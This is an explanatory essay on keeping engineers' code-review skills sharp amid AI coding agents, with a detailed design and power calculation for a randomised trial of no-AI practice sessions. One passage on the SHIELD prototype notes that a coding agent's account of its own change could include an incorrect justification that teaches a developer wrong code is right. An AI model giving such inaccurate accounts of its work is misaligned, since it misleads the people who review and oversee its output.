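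A session on the billing system could start from a complaint that one customer never got a bill. The engineer would reproduce the problem, step through the loop, find the stray `- 1` and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. She would practise debugging on real code and learn that nothing downstream checks for missing bills.

Looking for seeded faults is the closest exercise to code review. A colleague could put five faults into a copy of a module and give the engineer an hour to find them, without telling her how many there are. Pilots' recurrent training is a better precedent for this exercise than for a day of writing code, because instructors in flight simulators set up failures and watch how the crew responds. It is also the only option here that gives her a detection rate. The team loses the hour's output and the colleague's time, and a developer who wants a relaxing Friday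 probably won't choose it.

### Keeping the AI on

Engineers may not need to turn AI off to stay in practice. The simplest alternative is to ask it only about concepts and write the code themselves. Trio participants who did this scored about as well on the quiz as the no-AI group, though they chose to work that way rather than being assigned to. This approach loses most of the speedup from AI. Suppose an engineer who asks only conceptual questions works 1.1 times as fast as she would unaided, and an agent would make her 1.5 times as fast. Asking only conceptual questions all the time would reduce her output by 27% compared with using the agent. Doing so one day a week would reduce it by 5.3%, slightly less than the 6.7% for a day with no AI at all. The bigger advantage may be that she could keep to this rule on busy days, when she would give up on a full ban.

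Appfire's Ed Frederici suggested another alternative, the oral defence of accepted code, and offers his own career as support. He no longer regularly writes code for the business, but told IT Brew that he keeps his skill in architecture, the overall design of software, by thinking critically about everything his company develops. He may well be right about architecture, but somebody could defend the design of the billing function very well without noticing that it drops customer 201.

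An hour of explaining also produces no code, so at *s* = 1.5 the explainer loses three times as much output as in an hour of coding by hand, and the listener loses an hour too. The loss is smaller if the explanation replaces some review the team would have done anyway. Ten minutes on one risky change would be a reasonable start, with the listener asking what happens at the limits, such as one customer or 101.

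Some tools now build a check like this into developers' normal work. *Developer Trends October 2026* (Niaura, 2026) mentions Sphinx, which tests whether developers understand AI-generated code before they send it to the shared repository. This makes it harder to pass on code without reading it, but the test could become a formality, especially if developers can ask their agents for the answers.

Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, describe a gentler approach. They work at Accenture, a consulting firm, and are trying to restore the learning that used to happen by accident while developers looked for answers. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs alongside Claude Code inside the editor and works in several steps:

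1. The coding agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
2. SHIELD compares the concepts involved with a map of what the developer already seems to know, which it can build at first from code she wrote herself.
3. If it finds a likely gap, it adds a question to a queue that she can answer whenever she likes.
4. It assesses her answer, offers a short lesson if she needs one, and later checks whether she has understood.

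In the SHIELD example, an agent fixes a program that resends failed payment notifications at fixed intervals. The new version waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. A developer could easily approve the change because the tests pass. SHIELD prompts her to explain the main idea and gives her a lesson on the part she gets wrong.

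Mehra and colleagues haven't yet tested SHIELD with users, and the promising feedback they report came from inside their own organisation. They let the developer ignore the questions because interruptions would train her to dismiss them. But the engineers who most need the lessons are probably the busiest, and their queue will be the longest. Other researchers have tried stricter versions, in which learners must attempt the problem or explain the solution before they can see or accept the AI's code.

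SHIELD also bases its lessons on the coding agent's own account of its work, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to become a better reviewer. If the agent wrote `len(customers) - 1` as the end of the range by mistake, its account could include an incorrect justification, and the lesson could then teach the developer that the code is right. Working through the loop by hand with 201 customers would show the developer that the explanation was wrong. Inaccurate explanations also misled Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

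## How to test whether no-AI sessions improve review

A company with a few hundred engineers could find out in about a year whether no-AI sessions make them better reviewers. It would have to assign engineers to the sessions at random, because those who volunteer probably care more about their skills and may already review better.

### Three groups

The coding group spends half a day every two weeks for six months writing and debugging code in its own projects without AI. The review-practice group spends the same half-days reviewing old pull requests without AI, then compares its comments with the faults people later found in those pull requests. The no-change group works as usual.

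Without the review-practice group, the company couldn't tell whether writing code had caused any improvement in the coding group. The engineers might have improved because they had a regular afternoon of careful work away from the queue, or because they tried harder when the company took an interest in their skills. The review-practice group gets the same afternoon and interest but doesn't write new code.

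Review practice might also work better than programming without AI. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people, mostly professional developers, review a Java change with a security flaw in it. Those who had reviewed code more often in the past year were more likely to find the flaw. How often they programmed made no detectable difference, but 96% of them programmed every day, so the experiment had little chance of detecting one. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested 150 people, of whom only 65% programmed daily. Neither how often they programmed nor how often they reviewed code predicted who found the flaws. Neither experiment assigned people to program or review more, as the trial would.

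If the two kinds of practice work equally well, the company should choose coding, because it produces something useful and so the team loses less output.

Six months is a compromise. Skills seem to fade slowly, so a shorter trial would give the no-change group little time to get worse. But finding no difference after six months wouldn't rule out a benefit for someone who stops coding for five years.

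### The review test

Everyone takes a review test before the sessions start, at least a week after they end, and six months after they end. The delay before the second test matters because in the flight-simulator experiments the benefit of manual work was already shrinking within an hour or so. The last test shows whether any gain lasts once people stop practising.

In each test, a reviewer gets 16 short changes written by the company's coding agent. Ten contain one seeded fault each, and six have no known faults. She can run the code as she would at work but doesn't see an AI reviewer's comments, because with them the results would partly measure the AI. The organisers tell all three groups that some changes are faulty, but not how many. If they said nothing, the review-practice group, which has spent six months looking for faults in old changes, would guess that some were faulty and have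 an unfair advantage.

The faults should be ones that agents make. They can come from the company's own record of agent-written changes that it had to fix or roll back, or from published research. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews the research on such bugs. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared over 500,000 Python and Java samples and found that AI code had more high-risk security flaws and more leftover debugging code, while human code had more problems that make it hard to maintain. The models in that comparison are old, so the company's own record should come first.

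Each reviewer's ten faults should be drawn at random from a pool of about 60, and she should never see the same one twice. Faults vary widely in difficulty. In the 2021 experiment, 65% of reviewers found a textbook flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, but only 21% found a missing check for negative numbers. If a later test had easier faults than an earlier one, everyone would seem to have improved. The order of the files should be random too, because *First Come First Served* (2022) found that reviewers were less likely to spot one of two seeded defects when its file came last.

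The main outcome is the detection rate weighted by severity. Before the trial, the organisers give each fault a weight *w*, and a reviewer's score is the total weight of the faults she found divided by the total weight of all ten:

score = Σ(*w* of faults found) / Σ(*w* of all faults)

Suppose a test has two critical faults weighted 5 each, three serious faults weighted 3 each and five minor faults weighted 1 each, for a total of 24. A reviewer who finds all the minor faults and one serious fault scores 8/24, or 33%. A reviewer who finds both critical faults, all the serious faults and one minor fault scores 20/24, or 83%. Both found six of the ten faults, but most companies would much prefer the second reviewer for code such as billing.

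A reviewer could find every fault by objecting to every line, so the trial also has to count false alarms. The agent may have made its own mistakes in lines that nobody tampered with, so two people who don't know which group a reviewer was in should judge whether each objection is a false alarm. Before the trial, the organisers should write down how many extra false alarms they would accept for a given rise in detection, just as Shen and Tamkin filed their quiz's marking scheme before running their main experiment.

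Telling people that faults exist makes them look harder than they do at work. In the 2022 experiment, 33 people got ordinary instructions, and one (3%) noticed that the code could write a user's password into an error log. Of the 41 people asked to look for security problems, 46% noticed it. For a second flaw, an outdated method of scrambling passwords, the figures were 21% and 61%. The scheduled test therefore mostly measures whether people can recognise a fault. To see how they review on an ordinary day, the company could also put two or three seeded faults a year into each reviewer's normal queue. It would tell everyone about this at the start and block those changes from merging.

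### How many reviewers it takes

The calculation needs several assumptions. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the faults without practice and 70% with it, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. Select Statistics, a consultancy, publishes the standard formula, which gives the number of fault judgements per group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

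MRC CBU's table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 358 observations per group. If each reviewer is tested on ten faults, that is 36 reviewers per group.

The 60% is a reasonable guess. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites an average of 57% for formal inspections, but its own reviewers found 35% to 43% of defects. The 10-point gain is more speculative because nobody has measured one.

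Thirty-six reviewers would be enough only if each judgement were independent of the others. A good reviewer tends to find several of her ten faults and a poor one tends to miss several, so ten judgements from one person provide less information than ten judgements from ten people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a correction called the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of faults per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer. Most such correlations in education are between 0 and 0.20. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and each group needs 68 reviewers.

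Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, reports a result that was no longer statistically significant after this correction. The reviewers were AI systems, but the same statistics apply. One setup found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24 (p = 0.017). But the 24 attempts were three runs on each of eight pieces of code. When Kwon compared the setups by piece of code, the p-value rose to 0.0625, and Kwon dropped the claim. More runs on the same code wouldn't have helped, and Kwon estimates that it would take 12 to 25 different cases. The trial uses a pool of 60 faults for the same reason, since with only ten the result might depend on one or two of them.

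Giving each reviewer more faults helps only a little. With 20 faults each, the trial needs 52 reviewers per group, and no number of faults can bring that below 36. Adjusting for reviewers' scores on the test before the sessions helps more. If their ability is fairly stable, this would reduce the number needed from 68 per group to about 49. Weighting faults by severity, as in the example, would raise it from 68 to about 81, because a few heavily weighted faults would decide most of the score.

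The calculation so far compares practice with no practice, but the difference between coding practice and review practice will probably be smaller. If coding practice raised detection to 70% and review practice raised it to 65%, a trial would need about 261 reviewers per group to tell them apart. Three groups of that size would take nearly all of the 802 developers at the company that doubled its pull requests. A trial with 68 reviewers per group, or 204 in total, could therefore show that practice helps but probably not which kind is better.

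### When people use AI anyway

In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, stricter warnings did little to stop the no-AI group from using AI. The share who used it fell from 35% in the first pilot to about 25% in the second, and some used it in the quiz as well as the tasks.

If 35% of the coding group use AI in their sessions and gain nothing, the group's average gain falls from 10 points to 6.5. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so the study would need about 2.4 times as many participants.

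| Assumptions | Average gain | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements, everyone complies | 10 points | 36 |
| Correlation of 0.1, everyone complies | 10 points | 68 |
| Correlation of 0.1, 25% use AI | 7.5 points | 122 |
| Correlation of 0.1, 35% use AI | 6.5 points | 164 |

The no-change group can cause the same problem by practising. Many developers already avoid AI for some of their work, so some of this group will write code by hand without being asked. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains that the sample size needed depends on the difference between the groups in the share of people who get the treatment. If 65% of the coding group and 15% of the no-change group practise, the difference is 50 points and the trial needs four times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment. A larger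 sample doesn't remove bias, and *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out that the estimate is biased when one group takes up more of the other's treatment than the reverse.

The company should compare engineers by the group it assigned them to, whether or not they followed the rules. Engineers who manage a whole afternoon without AI may be more disciplined reviewers to begin with, so a comparison of only those who complied would no longer be random. The company should also recruit enough engineers to allow for some not complying. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* suggests checking partway through how many people comply and enlarging the trial if necessary.

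It is better still to prevent people in the no-AI group from using AI. Shen and Tamkin first detected AI use from records of participants copying the instructions and pasting in code. After they switched to a platform with screen recording, they found no AI use in the no-AI group in two pilots of 20 people. But the participants and the monitoring changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which change solved the problem.

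An employer can enforce the no-AI afternoons by switching off engineers' AI accounts and checking the usage logs. Recording their screens for six months would be hard to justify, but recording them during the three review tests would be easier to defend. Enforcement should be strictest during those tests, because an engineer who pastes a change into a chatbot on her phone would raise her group's score whether or not she had learned anything.

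Deadlines can also undermine the test. In METR's second trial, developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments and higher pay. A company could instead reduce the workload of both the coding group and the review-practice group by the time the sessions take, so that the groups differ only in the kind of practice. It should also recruit extra people, since some will leave before the last test. If a fifth leave, each group needs 85 reviewers at the start to have 68 at the end.

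### What one team can learn

A team of eight can't find out on its own whether its sessions work. Under the same assumptions as earlier, if everyone reviews ten faults before the sessions and ten after, the change in the team's detection rate will have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The team couldn't tell a real gain of 10 points from chance. Twenty-six such teams could run the full trial together if they used the same test and pool of faults.

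Seeded faults are still useful to a single team because they show which faults its reviewers miss. If seven of eight reviewers overlook the stray `- 1` in the billing function, the team has found a weakness in its reviews, whatever its average score. It could then add a test for 201 customers, which would take less time than a programme of practice.

The team can also find out why people miss a fault by telling them that the change contains one and letting them look again, which would take a few minutes. Braz and colleagues did this in the 2021 experiment. Of the 28 reviewers who had missed the database flaw, 13 found it on the second look, compared with seven of the 52 who had missed the negative numbers. Most of the 13 said they had needed a reminder to think about security, so a line in the review instructions might have been enough for them. The 45 who missed the negative numbers twice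 are better candidates for practice.

A small test can easily mislead a team. If the planted faults are so easy that everyone finds nine out of ten, the test can't show much benefit from practice, and the team may conclude that its reviewers are fine. The colleague who plants the faults will tend to choose ones that are quick to make, such as changing a plus to a minus, as in the mutation experiment. After two rounds, reviewers will learn to scan for flipped signs, and their scores will rise even though they are no better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the payment service's limit. Using real mistakes from the team's own bug fixes avoids this, as long as the reviewers don't remember them.

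Reviewers who know they are being tested will do much better than they do on a normal day with a dozen pull requests waiting. A team that catches 80% of faults on test day could catch far fewer in ordinary work. The team can check by hiding a few faults in its normal queue, provided everyone agrees in advance and the faulty changes are blocked from merging. If reviewers find most faults on test day but few in the queue, giving them fewer or smaller changes to review would help more than an AI-free session.
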